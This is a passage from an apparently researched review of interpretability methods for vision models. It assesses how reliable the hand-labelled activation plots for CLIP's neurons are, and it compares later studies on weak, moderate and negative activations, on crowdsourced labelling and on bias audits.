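More recent methods can leave the same gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to break CLIP's activations down into 24,576 features. One feature responds to the Brazilian flag, Rio de Janeiro and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach. Another responds to the Brandenburg Gate, Oktoberfest and the German football team. The researchers interpreted the features mainly from their highest-activating images. They also found that some similar pictures, such as those of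 Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag, did not activate the Brazil feature. This is a useful test of the feature's selectivity among national symbols, but it doesn't show whether the feature responds moderately to people whose appearance the model associates with Brazil.

An alternative is to test whole models on pictures of people instead of studying individual neurons. In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) gave four models photographs of faces and measured which of several captions, such as "A person from China", each model matched best to each face. BLIP-2, a related image-text model, matched 80% of Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo and 67% of White faces to the United States. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, favoured Ethiopia and Brazil for Black faces. The test has no "impossible to tell" option, so it probably exaggerates how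 strongly the models link faces to countries.

The researchers also added traits to the captions and interpreted some of the results as stereotypes. That interpretation is less convincing, because the chosen country often stayed the same whether the trait was good or bad. For Black faces, OpenCLIP most often chose Ethiopia when the trait was "smart", "honest", "lazy" or "violent", and Brazil when it was "hardworking" or "criminal". These results are better evidence that the model links appearance to particular countries than that it links those countries to particular traits.

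An audit can also choose units by how consistently they respond to a group. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, broke CLIP's output into features, much as Stevens and colleagues had done. They looked for features that were active for at least a set share of one group's faces but for a smaller share of every other group's. This test of recall counts weak and strong activations equally, so it would suit finding a response like the Africa neuron's middle range. It wouldn't find the flags, because all the pictures were of faces.

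They then switched off the features they had found for race and had CLIP retrieve faces for neutral descriptions, such as occupations. The racial mix of these faces scored 43.5 for unevenness, compared with 57.6 when they switched off random features. However, this setting replaced CLIP's output entirely with the second network's reconstruction, which reduced accuracy on an easy image-classification test from 99.5% to 59.1%. A milder setting kept accuracy at 97.5%, but the unevenness scores were much closer, at 55.8 with the race features off and 61.0 with random features off.

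Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, also counted how often neurons fire. They studied the language side of three models that answer questions about pictures, covering 25 cultures. For each neuron n and culture c, they calculated P_n(c), the share of text and image tokens (the small pieces a model processes) for which the neuron's activation was above zero. Their new score is the gap between a neuron's highest and second-highest P_n values, so a neuron scores well if it fires much more often for one culture than for any other, however strongly it fires. Switching off the 1% of neurons with the best scores for a culture harmed answers about that culture more than answers about others. They tested this on questions they hadn't used to choose the neurons, so the result can't be an artefact of the selection.

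In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether parts of a model that look biased affect its decisions. They studied gender in a version of CLIP built from attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image. They identified four of the 384 heads as likely carriers of gender bias and replaced each one's output with its average over all images. The association between a person's gender and the occupation CLIP predicted fell from 0.381 to 0.362, on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy rose slightly. Replacing random heads from the same layers didn't have the same effect.

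The reduction is only about 5%, so most of the gender bias must lie elsewhere in the model. The researchers also found that neutralising a head can push predictions towards a different bias instead of removing bias. But the random control lets readers attribute the change to those particular heads. Goh and colleagues report no comparable experiment for the Africa, terrorism or immigration neurons.

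## How reliable are the hand-made labels?

The article credits all the labelling to Nick Cammarata, who also wrote the sections on identity and emotion, so the person who labelled the Trump and mental-illness images probably interpreted the results too. Goh and colleagues report no second labeller and no measure of how consistent the labels are. Distill, the online journal that published the article, lists its three anonymous reviews only by number, so the listing doesn't show whether any reviewer questioned the plots.

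### What random mistakes would do

Suppose the labeller gives the wrong answer about a category at a fixed rate η, whatever the image shows. If the category's true share of a bin is p, the plot will show

p′ = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p.

If a labeller gets a random 10% of images wrong (η = 10%), a true share of 0% appears as 10% and a true share of 100% appears as 90%. Random mistakes therefore flatten the lines. They can't produce a steady rise towards the top of the range, because a labeller who can't see the activations makes mistakes equally often at every level.

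The Trump plot also limits how common such mistakes could have been. Under this formula, the plotted share of a common category can't exceed 1 − η. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were labelled as related to Trump, so the error rate for that label must have been below 10% there. It could have been much higher in the middle of the range, where pictures are harder to classify.

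A second labeller would help to measure the errors in the middle. If P_o is the observed rate of agreement and P_e the rate expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two labellers each put 5% of the images in a category and agree on 95% of all images, kappa is only 0.47, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.05² + 0.95²). Each labeller would include only half of the images that the other put in the category.

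High agreement still wouldn't prove that the labels are right, because two colleagues who both count every political rally as related to Trump could agree on every image.

### Categories chosen with a hypothesis in mind

Cammarata chose the categories after seeing the images and with a hypothesis about each neuron, but blinding limits the bias this could introduce. If a category is unrelated to the activation, its line should be flat apart from chance variation, even if the labeller expected a slope.

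That protection is weaker for borderline images, because the labeller can often guess what the neuron would respond to. Take a bin of 50 images in which 20 clearly relate to Trump, 20 clearly don't, and 10 show crowds with a few red hats. The line could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how the labeller treats the crowds. If such images are most common in the middle of the range, a generous definition makes the line rise more gradually than a strict one. The claim about the top of the range holds either way, but the labeller's definition partly determines the line's shape in the middle.

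A labeller with a hypothesis in mind can also miss a secondary response. If the mental-illness neuron responded moderately to black-and-white portraits of any mood, a labeller thinking about emotions might file most of them under "sad", and the plot would then seem to confirm the hypothesis. This is a serious weakness because the method is meant to reveal what the top-activating images leave out.

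One remedy is to use half the images to choose categories and write rules for borderline cases, then give the other half to people to label without telling them which neuron the images come from. Unless the researchers sampled more images, halving a bin of 32 would widen the margin of error for a share of 50% from about ±17 to ±24 percentage points. Goh and colleagues did something similar for one category when they used new pictures to test a finding about civil rights that was based on four images.

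### Images that fit two categories

In the CLIP procedure, each image goes into one category, but many images have several relevant features. In an invented bin of 50 images for the Africa neuron, 20 show a flag, 15 show a person of African appearance, and 15 show both:

| Rule for images with both | Flags | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a flag | 70% | 30% |
| Count as a person | 40% | 60% |
| Allow both labels | 70% | 60% |

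Changing the rule reverses which category seems to dominate, and the article doesn't state a rule. This matters for the regime change that the article reports for this neuron.

The rule should make little difference among images that activate the neuron moderately, because flags are rare and most of these images probably contain none. The claim that ethnicity dominates the middle of the activation range is therefore more reliable than the claim that national symbols dominate the top, where images with both features are most likely to appear.

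Letting the labeller tick every category that applies would solve the problem. The lines would no longer add up to 100%, but each would show how common its feature is, whatever else is in the picture.

### Clocks, curves and causes

Even an accurate label may not name what the neuron responds to. For example, the top-activating images for the curve neuron 3b:379 include clocks. Three careful labellers with a "clock" category would have agreed with one another, and the line for that category might well have risen towards the top activations, even though the neuron responds to curves, not clocks.

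Cammarata and colleagues addressed this with attribution, their method of tracing an activation back to the previous layer's outputs. The resulting pictures showed that the neuron responded to the curves in the images.

The clocks may not have been entirely incidental, though, because curve neurons also respond to small lines at right angles to the curve. The team suggested this could be because many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, but they also had several other explanations and didn't clearly favour any of them.

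Attribution also exposed labelling mistakes by revealing faint curves that Cammarata had missed once afterimages set in. Most of these mistakes were curves labelled "unrelated", so they weren't random in the sense of the formula above, and they made the neuron look less selective than it was.

Attribution is limited too, because it goes back only one layer and a person still has to interpret the resulting picture. A more direct test is to change the image and measure how the activation changes. The team drew artificial curves and varied their direction and radius. Some of these drawings, which contained no clock or other object, activated curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

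The CLIP article reports no attribution from the images to the neurons in its three plots. Its closest equivalent to the drawn curves is the pictures of single words, which contain nothing except black text on a white background. When the word "Ghana" activates the Africa neuron, the text must be the cause. The responses to photographs are less certain:

- Moderate activations of the Africa neuron might come from people's faces, but also from their clothes, the setting or the style of photography.
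- Sport might inhibit the mental-illness neuron because it suggests good health, or because sports pictures tend to have bright colours and open spaces.
- A crowd might activate the Trump neuron because of a name on a distant placard that the labeller didn't notice.

Afterimages are less likely to be a problem for the CLIP labels, because the labeller wasn't looking for the same shape for hours. But anyone's standards can drift over hundreds of images. Sorting 100 of them again a few weeks later would measure this drift.

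Tracing connections in CLIP is feasible. *clip enrichment circuits*, a project that built on the article, examined individual units and their connections. It used the smaller RN50 model because the weights of RN50-x4 weren't public at the time. A simpler check would be to cover one part of an image at a time and record how much the activation falls. This would show whether the response to a politician depends on the face or on the sign behind it. With 81 grid positions and 650 images, the check would take about 53,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the millions of images that Goh and colleagues checked to fill the outermost bins.

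### Can paid strangers do the labelling?

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper way to collect labels from across the activation range. The labels come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each task, a worker sees 15 images and a description, such as "lizard", and selects the images that match. Workers don't see the activations. Each description is a separate question, so an image can match several.

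Earlier crowdsourced studies mostly tested whether a description fits a neuron's top-activating images. This study estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described thing across all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron.

To reduce the cost, the researchers sample the images that affect the correlation most. They first use SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to guess which images match the description. They then draw image i with probability

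q_i = 0.8 s_i + 0.2 / N,

where N is the number of images and s_i is proportional to |ā_i c̄_i|. Here ā_i is the neuron's activation and c̄_i is SigLIP's guess, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. Afterwards, each label gets a weight of 1 / (N q_i), so that the images they oversampled don't distort the result.

This sampling also gives information about recall, which the CLIP plots mostly lack. If 1% of images match the description and SigLIP identifies them perfectly, c̄ is about 10 for a matching image and −0.1 for any other. At the same activation, s_i is about 100 times as large for a matching image as for a non-matching one. The sample will therefore include many matching images that barely activate the neuron.

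The benefit of sampling with SigLIP depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% of the true value under uniform sampling to 9% where SigLIP recognised the concept almost perfectly. Where SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was about 27% with either method. Sampling in proportion to the square of the activation needs no second model. It was much more accurate than uniform sampling, but less accurate overall than sampling with SigLIP.

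### Combining several ratings

In a test of ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine workers per image, the workers disagreed with ImageNet's labels about 23% of the time. In an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts, so the rate can vary considerably between tests.

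An error rate of 23% would badly damage a conditional-probability plot. By the formula for random mistakes, true shares of 0% and 100% would appear as 23% and 77%. The researchers' solution is to collect several ratings and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the image really matches:

P(match | ratings) = πL₁ / (πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀).

Here π is the probability of a match before anyone has rated the image. L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of getting those ratings if the image does and doesn't match. If k of r workers say yes, L₁ = (1 − η)^k η^(r − k), and L₀ is the same with η and 1 − η swapped. For three workers and an error rate of 23%, this gives:

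| Workers who say yes | If π is 5% | If π is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 97% |
| 2 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3% |

A majority vote would accept any image with two votes out of three. For a rare category, such an image is usually a false alarm.

The researchers either used 5% as the starting probability for every image or took it from SigLIP, and the SigLIP probabilities gave more accurate results. But using SigLIP is risky in a study of bias in CLIP. Both models learned from images and captions, so SigLIP may share the association being studied and pass it on to the labels.

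According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the sampling method reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and combining ratings this way reduced the number of ratings per image about 3-fold. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold. The final study cost $2,160 and tested 1,000 descriptions of neurons in two ImageNet models, with 180 images and three workers for each. The best of the five methods for generating descriptions, and the only one designed to explain the whole activation range, achieved an average correlation of only about 0.2.

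Agreement among the workers was poor. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.40 in the test with ten neurons and between 0.19 and 0.27 in the final study. The researchers attribute this partly to careless answers and partly to unclear descriptions. When three of the researchers rated images for the ten test neurons, kappa was 0.77. This is mildly reassuring about the CLIP plots, because Cammarata was also a researcher with a reason to be careful. But it is easier to decide whether a picture contains a lizard than whether it is related to mental illness.

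### What would it cost to check the CLIP plots?

At the prices in the 2026 study, one worker's judgement of one image costs $0.004, including the website's fee. The table shows the estimated cost of relabelling 1,500 images, roughly the number in the three CLIP plots, with eight categories per neuron. The estimates assume a trained labeller earns $30 an hour and spends ten seconds on each image, ticking every category that applies.

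| Labellers per image | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three crowd workers | 36,000 yes-or-no judgements | $144 |
| Nine crowd workers | 108,000 yes-or-no judgements | $432 |
| Three trained labellers | 12.5 hours in total | $375 |

Cost is therefore no obstacle to checking the labels, although a new team would first have to sample its own images. If each crowd worker made independent mistakes 23% of the time, a majority vote of three workers would be wrong about 13% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 3.5%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult images. Three trained labellers who don't know which neuron they are labelling seem the best value.

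The number of people per image also depends on the purpose. Let B be the total number of judgements the budget allows, and r the number of people who judge each image. The variance of a category's estimated share of a bin is

(r σ_b² + σ_w²) / B,

where σ_b² measures how much images differ from one another and σ_w² how much people differ over the same image. This is smallest when r = 1. For the share alone, it's better to label more images than to label the same ones again. But with one person per image, there is no way to tell how much people disagree.

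Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* reports that the one to five raters per item typically used to test AI systems are often too few to capture natural disagreement. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) found that for many common measures, even five to ten responses per item aren't enough for reliable significance tests.

For flags and printed words, most disagreements will be simple mistakes, and three labellers should be enough. For perceived ethnicity or signs of mental illness, people may disagree because the image is ambiguous. Bayes' rule as used in the 2026 study assumes that every image has one right answer, so it would hide such disagreement. For those categories, it would be better to have ten or more people label a subset of the images and plot the range of their answers.

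## Do other studies of image models find different content at weaker activations?

One of the three CLIP plots, for the Africa neuron, showed a clear change of subject between strong and medium activations, but three neurons chosen by hand can't show how common such changes are. Later studies have examined weaker activations in other networks, usually with automatic labels and often for many more neurons. They generally find that a label taken from the top images fits weaker activations badly. This can happen because the neuron responds to something else at moderate levels, or because the image collection has too few pictures of what activates the neuron most strongly.

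### When the collection runs out of examples

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) introduced an automatic way to label neurons. It used CLIP only as the labelling tool and studied two ordinary classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. CLIP scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each picture. The method then picks a word that fits the neuron's top-activating images well and those of other neurons less well. The version Oikarinen and Weng preferred uses only each neuron's top 100 pictures.

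In an appendix, they took the neurons with the clearest labels and drew random pictures from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many pictures from the wider ranges were only slightly related to them. Colour labels fitted the wider ranges better than object labels did. They judged the fit by eye and gave no scores.

As they point out, this is partly to be expected, because their collection doesn't contain many pictures of each object. ImageNet's validation set, which they used in most of their experiments, has 50,000 pictures, or 50 for each of 1,000 classes. Suppose that a neuron ranks all 50 pictures of one class above everything else:

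| Range | Number of pictures | Share from the neuron's class |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 50 | 100% |
| Top 1% | 500 | 10% |
| Top 5% | 2,500 | 2% |

Even a perfect detector for one breed of dog would therefore seem to stop detecting that breed by the top 1%, because no pictures of it would be left. Pictures containing a colour such as red don't run out so soon, because there are thousands of them.

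The appendix shows that the top images are a poor guide to the top 5%, but it doesn't show whether these neurons are more like neuron A or neuron B in the lighthouse example. To find out, one would have to check whether the pictures that don't fit the label have anything in common. The CLIP plots are less vulnerable to this problem because their bins have equal width. If only 50 pictures activate a neuron very strongly, the top bins contain only those 50.

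### A separate label for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked for common content at every activation level. They mainly studied a ResNet-18 and repeated parts of the analysis on AlexNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They didn't use CLIP, even for labelling. Their labels came from ADE20K, a collection of scene images annotated to show which pixels belong to which object.

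For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and collect the neuron's non-zero activations at all positions.
2. Divide them into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values together.
3. For each range, mark the positions in each picture where the activation falls within it.
4. Find the label that best matches the marked positions. A label has up to three terms, joined by "and", "or" or "and not".

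The measure of fit is intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ S| / Σ |M ∪ S|,

where M is the set of marked positions in a picture, S is the set of positions that the label covers, and the sums run over all pictures. If 100 positions are marked and the label covers 200, with 50 in common, the score is 50 / 250 = 20%.

A full search would be slow, so they found a way to rule out most labels without calculating their exact scores. In a test on 100 neurons, this cut the average number of exact calculations from 39,656 to 129, and the time per neuron from more than an hour to less than two minutes. They chose five ranges because 10 or 15 mostly produced repeated labels.

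Some labels were vague combinations such as "black or blue or grey". The method also gave labels of this kind to every range in untrained networks, so they seem to be what it returns when activations have no particular content. The table shows how often each range received such a default label, in 128 randomly chosen neurons:

| Range | ResNet-18, after the ReLU | DenseNet-161, without a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
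| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% |

The lowest range in ResNet-18 is just above zero, but activations in DenseNet-161 can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle range. The most negative activations received a default label in only 5% of neurons, the same as the most positive ones.

This agrees with the CLIP plots, in which strongly inhibiting images also have recognisable content, and suggests that the finding isn't peculiar to CLIP or to one labeller's judgement. A specific label can still fit poorly. In a sample of 50 DenseNet neurons, the label covered on average only 35% of the marked positions in the most negative range and 28% in the most positive.

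In networks with a ReLU, La Rosa and colleagues often found what they call progressive specialisation above the lowest activation ranges. Weaker activations correspond to general things, such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones to more particular objects. For example, neuron 455 responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rises, much as CLIP's mental-illness neuron goes from sadness to depression. Neuron 368 is more like the Africa neuron, or even more extreme, because its labels for different ranges include windmills, closets and amusement parks.

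### How common are changes of content?

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected the labels of 128 neurons by hand. They judged that about 85% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range, and about 15% responded to related things throughout. An earlier study by Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, which looked only at the strongest activations, had found that 31% of neurons were polysemantic.

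This comparison probably exaggerates how much more mixed the weaker activations are, because looking at five ranges gives more chances to find a mismatch. If each range independently had a 31% chance of containing something unrelated, the share of neurons with at least one mismatch would be

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%,

even if the weaker ranges were no more mixed than the strongest. The ranges of a real neuron aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the jump from 31% to 85% is weak evidence on its own. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective.

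Another difficulty is that they label positions within pictures, whereas the CLIP plots label whole pictures. They observed that weaker activations often surround the object that causes the strongest ones. A photograph of a windmill could then contribute "windmill" to the highest range and "sky" to a lower one, even if a picture of empty sky wouldn't activate the neuron. The CLIP plots avoid this because each picture appears at only one activation level.

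La Rosa and colleagues ran another test relevant to the colours in *CLIP-Dissect*. For 100 neurons, they gradually widened the range from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Labels for colours became more common and labels for objects rarer. They argue that the size of the labelled areas can't explain this, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average. But average area doesn't measure how many pictures contain a given colour or object, so as the range widens, pictures of a particular object may still run out long before pictures containing a particular colour.

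### Testing a label on new pictures

Another approach is to collect new pictures that match a neuron's label and see whether they activate the neuron. This reverses the method behind the CLIP plots and is closer to the second chart for the Trump neuron.

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, labelled a layer of 64 neurons in a ResNet50V2 that they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene. They did not study CLIP or use it for labelling. For each neuron, they compared pictures that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation with pictures that produced at most 20%. A reasoning program then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the label that best separated the two groups. The method excluded pictures between 20% and 80%, so the labels do not cover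 the middle of the range.

They then searched Google Images for each label. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures (the target images) activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum. Fourteen of the 64 neurons never activated, and 20 of the other 50 had confirmed labels. On pictures they had set aside, 19 of these 20 neurons responded significantly more to target images than to pictures found with other labels.

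However, the reported percentages can't refer to the 80% threshold. For neuron 1, which they labelled "crosswalk", that threshold is 8.72. They report that 91% of the 47 target images set aside for this test reached it, but also that the median activation was 4.13. If 91% of the images had reached 8.72, the median would be at least 8.72.

In all 20 neurons, the median activation for non-target images is 0 when the reported percentage is below 50% and positive when it is above 50%. This suggests that the percentages count every picture with an activation above zero. If so, a confirmed label means only that most of its pictures activate the neuron at least a little.

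On that reading, the results are more informative about weak activations than intended. The "road" neuron responded to all 42 road pictures in the final test, but also to 74% of the pictures found with other labels. Its average activation was 6.15 for the road pictures and 2.68 for the others. A weak response from this neuron would therefore be poor evidence that a picture shows a road.

Some of the other pictures that activated the crosswalk neuron came from searches for "central reservation", "road and car" and "fire hydrant". Dalal and colleagues suggest the neuron may respond to other parts of a road. This fits the pattern in the Trump neuron, where people associated with Trump produce weaker activations. But Dalal and colleagues didn't sort these pictures into categories by activation level, so we can't tell from their study whether most pictures in the middle of the range show roads.

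The main test used only one threshold, but Dalal and colleagues compared several in an earlier exploration by varying which pictures they used to generate the labels. In one version, they counted any picture with an activation above zero as a positive example, and in another, only pictures with at least 80% of the maximum activation. They found little difference in how often pictures matching the resulting labels activated the neurons.

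That might suggest that content changes little with activation, but the evidence is weak. The network was only partly trained and performed poorly, and each label was a list of 50 terms. Two such lists could differ a lot and still lead to pictures that activate the same neuron.

### A more recent test with generated pictures

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used an image generator instead of an image search. They studied two ResNets and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They used CLIP only to match images with words.

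Their method uses the whole distribution of a neuron's activations only to decide whether the neuron is worth labelling. It divides the 99th percentile by the median and keeps the neuron if the result is above 10. It then takes the top 20 images, crops each one to its most active region, groups similar crops and finds words for each group.

To check a label, the method generates new pictures from it and counts how many activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original pictures do. One neuron had two proposed labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Both labels came from strongly activating images, but 98% of the "curly dense coat" pictures passed the threshold, compared with only 26% of the "small round beards" pictures.

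On a ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the generated pictures passed, compared with 58% for labels from *CLIP-Dissect*. But Ji and colleagues discard labels that score below the initial average and recalculate the average from the rest, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification step, the figure was 73%, which still suggests that their labels are better, but by a smaller margin.

The test can detect a wrong label but not an incomplete one. Pictures of lighthouses would strongly activate both neuron A and neuron B, so the label "lighthouse" would pass for both. Ji and colleagues chose not to label weaker activations because they thought the results might be ambiguous. That concern is reasonable if the aim is a short label, but an ambiguous result would describe a neuron like B more accurately than a clear one.

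### Recent work on CLIP and similar models

Researchers also still use top-activating images to study CLIP itself. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of CLIP called ViT-B/32. It uses sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network described earlier, which break activations down into features. The study mostly measures how changing a feature affects CLIP's output.

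Joseph and colleagues show the top-activating images for neurons and features. Each neuron's images are mixed, while each feature's images share a single theme, such as blond hair, water or written text. The mixed images clearly show that the neurons respond to several unrelated things. The single-theme images are weaker evidence that the features respond to only one thing, because a feature may still respond to others at moderate levels, as the Africa neuron does.

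Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues used more of the activation range in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer classifier. SigLIP is similar to CLIP, but they did not study OpenAI's CLIP or use it for labelling.

For each feature, they took the ten pictures with the highest average activation, divided each into a grid of 16 patches and had an image-to-text model describe every patch. They then gave a language model the descriptions from five of these pictures, with each patch's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it propose an explanation. The input therefore distinguished patches that activated the feature strongly, moderately or not at all.

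A language model then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on the other five top images and five random ones. Each feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, the vision model and the image collection.

These graded activations don't show what is in pictures that activate the feature only moderately, because all the pictures used to write the explanation are still top-activating ones. A moderate score only shows what else is in a picture that strongly activates the feature. If an Africa feature responded strongly to flags and moderately to faces, the explanation could mention the faces only if they appeared in the same pictures as the flags.

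The random pictures help, but probably not much for moderate activations. In the sparsest autoencoders, fewer than 1% of feature activations were above zero, so most random pictures would contain few patches that activated the feature. An explanation could then score well by distinguishing strong activations from zero, even if it was wrong about moderate ones. Chiaburu and colleagues tested their scores against people's judgements and found a correlation of 0.62, but the test covered only two features and 14 pictures, and the 95% interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87.

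### Do any of these studies replicate a CLIP plot?

None of these six studies repeats the plot for the Trump, Africa or mental-illness neuron, or makes a similar one for another CLIP neuron. Only Joseph and colleagues studied OpenAI's CLIP, and they used a version with a different architecture from RN50-x4. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* and the crowdsourcing study *Beyond Top Activations* covered more of the activation range, but mainly in ImageNet models.

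The closest support comes from La Rosa and colleagues, who found different labels at different activation levels and specific labels for strongly negative activations. But their method, applied to CLIP with the same annotations, couldn't have found the change in the Africa neuron. The annotations come from ADE20K, which labels objects such as streets and windmills but not people's apparent ethnicity, so the search would have had no suitable label for the middle of the range. Cammarata could create that category after seeing the pictures.

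## Do weak and negative activations affect what the model does?

The labelled plots show which images produce each level of activation, but not whether that level changes the model's output. A range of activations can have no effect because the next step discards it, even if its images are easy to recognise, and a range whose images nobody can label can still change which of two captions the model chooses. We can mostly settle the question for negative activations by reading CLIP's published code. Weak positive activations require experiments, and most of those so far are on other networks.

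### What happens to a negative value

The table uses invented numbers to show how the last block of the network computes one neuron's activation at one grid position. The block adds its own result to its input, then applies the ReLU.

| Picture | Block's input | Block's own result | Sum, before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow flag | 2 | −8 | −6 | 0 |
| Brick wall | 2 | −2.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
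| Trump at a podium | 2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Trump at a podium, rainbow flag behind | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The flag and the wall are far apart before the ReLU and identical after it.

Attention pooling directly follows this last ReLU, and in IQA-PyTorch's copy of the code, no connection lets the sum bypass the ReLU. The negative values in the plots therefore can't affect the output. This assumes that Goh and colleagues recorded the sum that enters the ReLU, which is what "pre-ReLU" normally means. If they had recorded the block's own result before the addition, some negative values could still affect the output. For example, adding a result of −3 to an input of 5 gives 2, which passes through the ReLU.

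The zero still carries some information, because it differs from the neuron's average output. The model can use it as a sign that the picture is probably not about Trump.

The left half of a plot can still show which cues lower the neuron's activation. In the last row of the table, the flag lowers the response by 8, from 12 to 4, and this reduction does reach the output. Real cues don't add up this exactly, because they pass through many earlier layers first. A negative value also shows roughly how much more evidence in favour a picture would need for the neuron to fire.

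The order of pictures within the negative range deserves less attention. During training, a network adjusts its weights according to how a small change in each value would alter the loss. Below zero, a small change alters nothing after the ReLU, so training doesn't directly push a picture's activation from −1 to −6. Strongly negative activations are probably a by-product of cues that matter in other pictures. Fortnite's place near the bottom of the Trump neuron's range doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP uses a contrast between the two.

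This applies only to the ResNet versions of CLIP. The vision-transformer versions use a smoother function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU turns −0.5 into about −0.15 but −3 into about −0.004, so a slightly negative input can have more effect than a strongly negative one.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest images?

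Oikarinen and Weng measured this for positive activations in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, set one channel at a time to zero, and recorded what changed for each of the 50,000 validation images. They defined the impact of neuron k on image x as

I_k(x) = [ΔAcc_k(x) − ΔL_k(x)] / 2.

ΔAcc is the neuron's effect on whether the network classifies an image correctly, as a fraction of all the network's correct answers. ΔL is the neuron's effect on the loss for that image, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps. The images were then ranked by activation to calculate what share of the total impact, ignoring signs, came from the top of the ranking.

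Averaged over the whole network, the top 100 images accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's impact and the top 10% for 31%. The last group of layers, which is the most comparable to the CLIP neurons, was somewhat more concentrated. Subtracting their cumulative figures from one another gives the following:

| Images, ranked by activation | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average image |
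|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 2.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.2% to 2% | 11.6% | 6.4 |
| 2% to 10% | 25.8% | 3.2 |
| 10% to 50% | 45.2% | 1.1 |
| Bottom half | 15.4% | 0.3 |

A strongly activating image matters about ten times as much as an average one, but such images are so rare that they contribute little to the total. The region above 30 standard deviations in a CLIP plot holds at most about one image in 900, so all of it would fit inside the first row.

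The measure probably overstates how much weak activations matter. It ignores signs, so thousands of tiny changes add up even if half of them help and half of them hurt. Setting a neuron to zero also removes any constant part of its output, which affects every image but can't help tell one from another. The activations come after a ReLU, so the study includes no negative values.

### Can the top images predict the rest?

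Oikarinen and Weng also tested whether a description based on strong activations predicts weaker ones. They used SigLIP, the image-text model that also appears in the crowdsourcing study, to estimate how likely each description was to apply to each of 10,000 held-out images, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's real activations. For the last layer of the ResNet-50, three earlier methods that concentrate on the strongest activations had average correlations of 0.09, 0.12 and 0.19. The best of these accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in activations, calculated by squaring the correlation.

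Their alternative describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in image x. The method chooses the concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activation over its whole range, and stops adding concepts when another one would hardly improve the prediction. In this layer, it used an average of between four and five concepts per neuron.

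One of their examples, neuron 136, responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. With invented weights of 6 for "ski slope" and 2 for "dog", the formula gives 6 for a skier, 2 for a poodle and 8 for a dog on a ski slope. A description based on the top images would mention only the snow. The same kind of sum might explain the Africa neuron, with a large weight for flags and a small one for people's appearance.

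The weighted sums reached an average correlation of 0.38, which means they explained about 14% of the variation. Some of their advantage over earlier methods came from using one version of SigLIP to write the descriptions and another to test them. Testing with CLIP instead lowered the correlation to 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the best earlier method.

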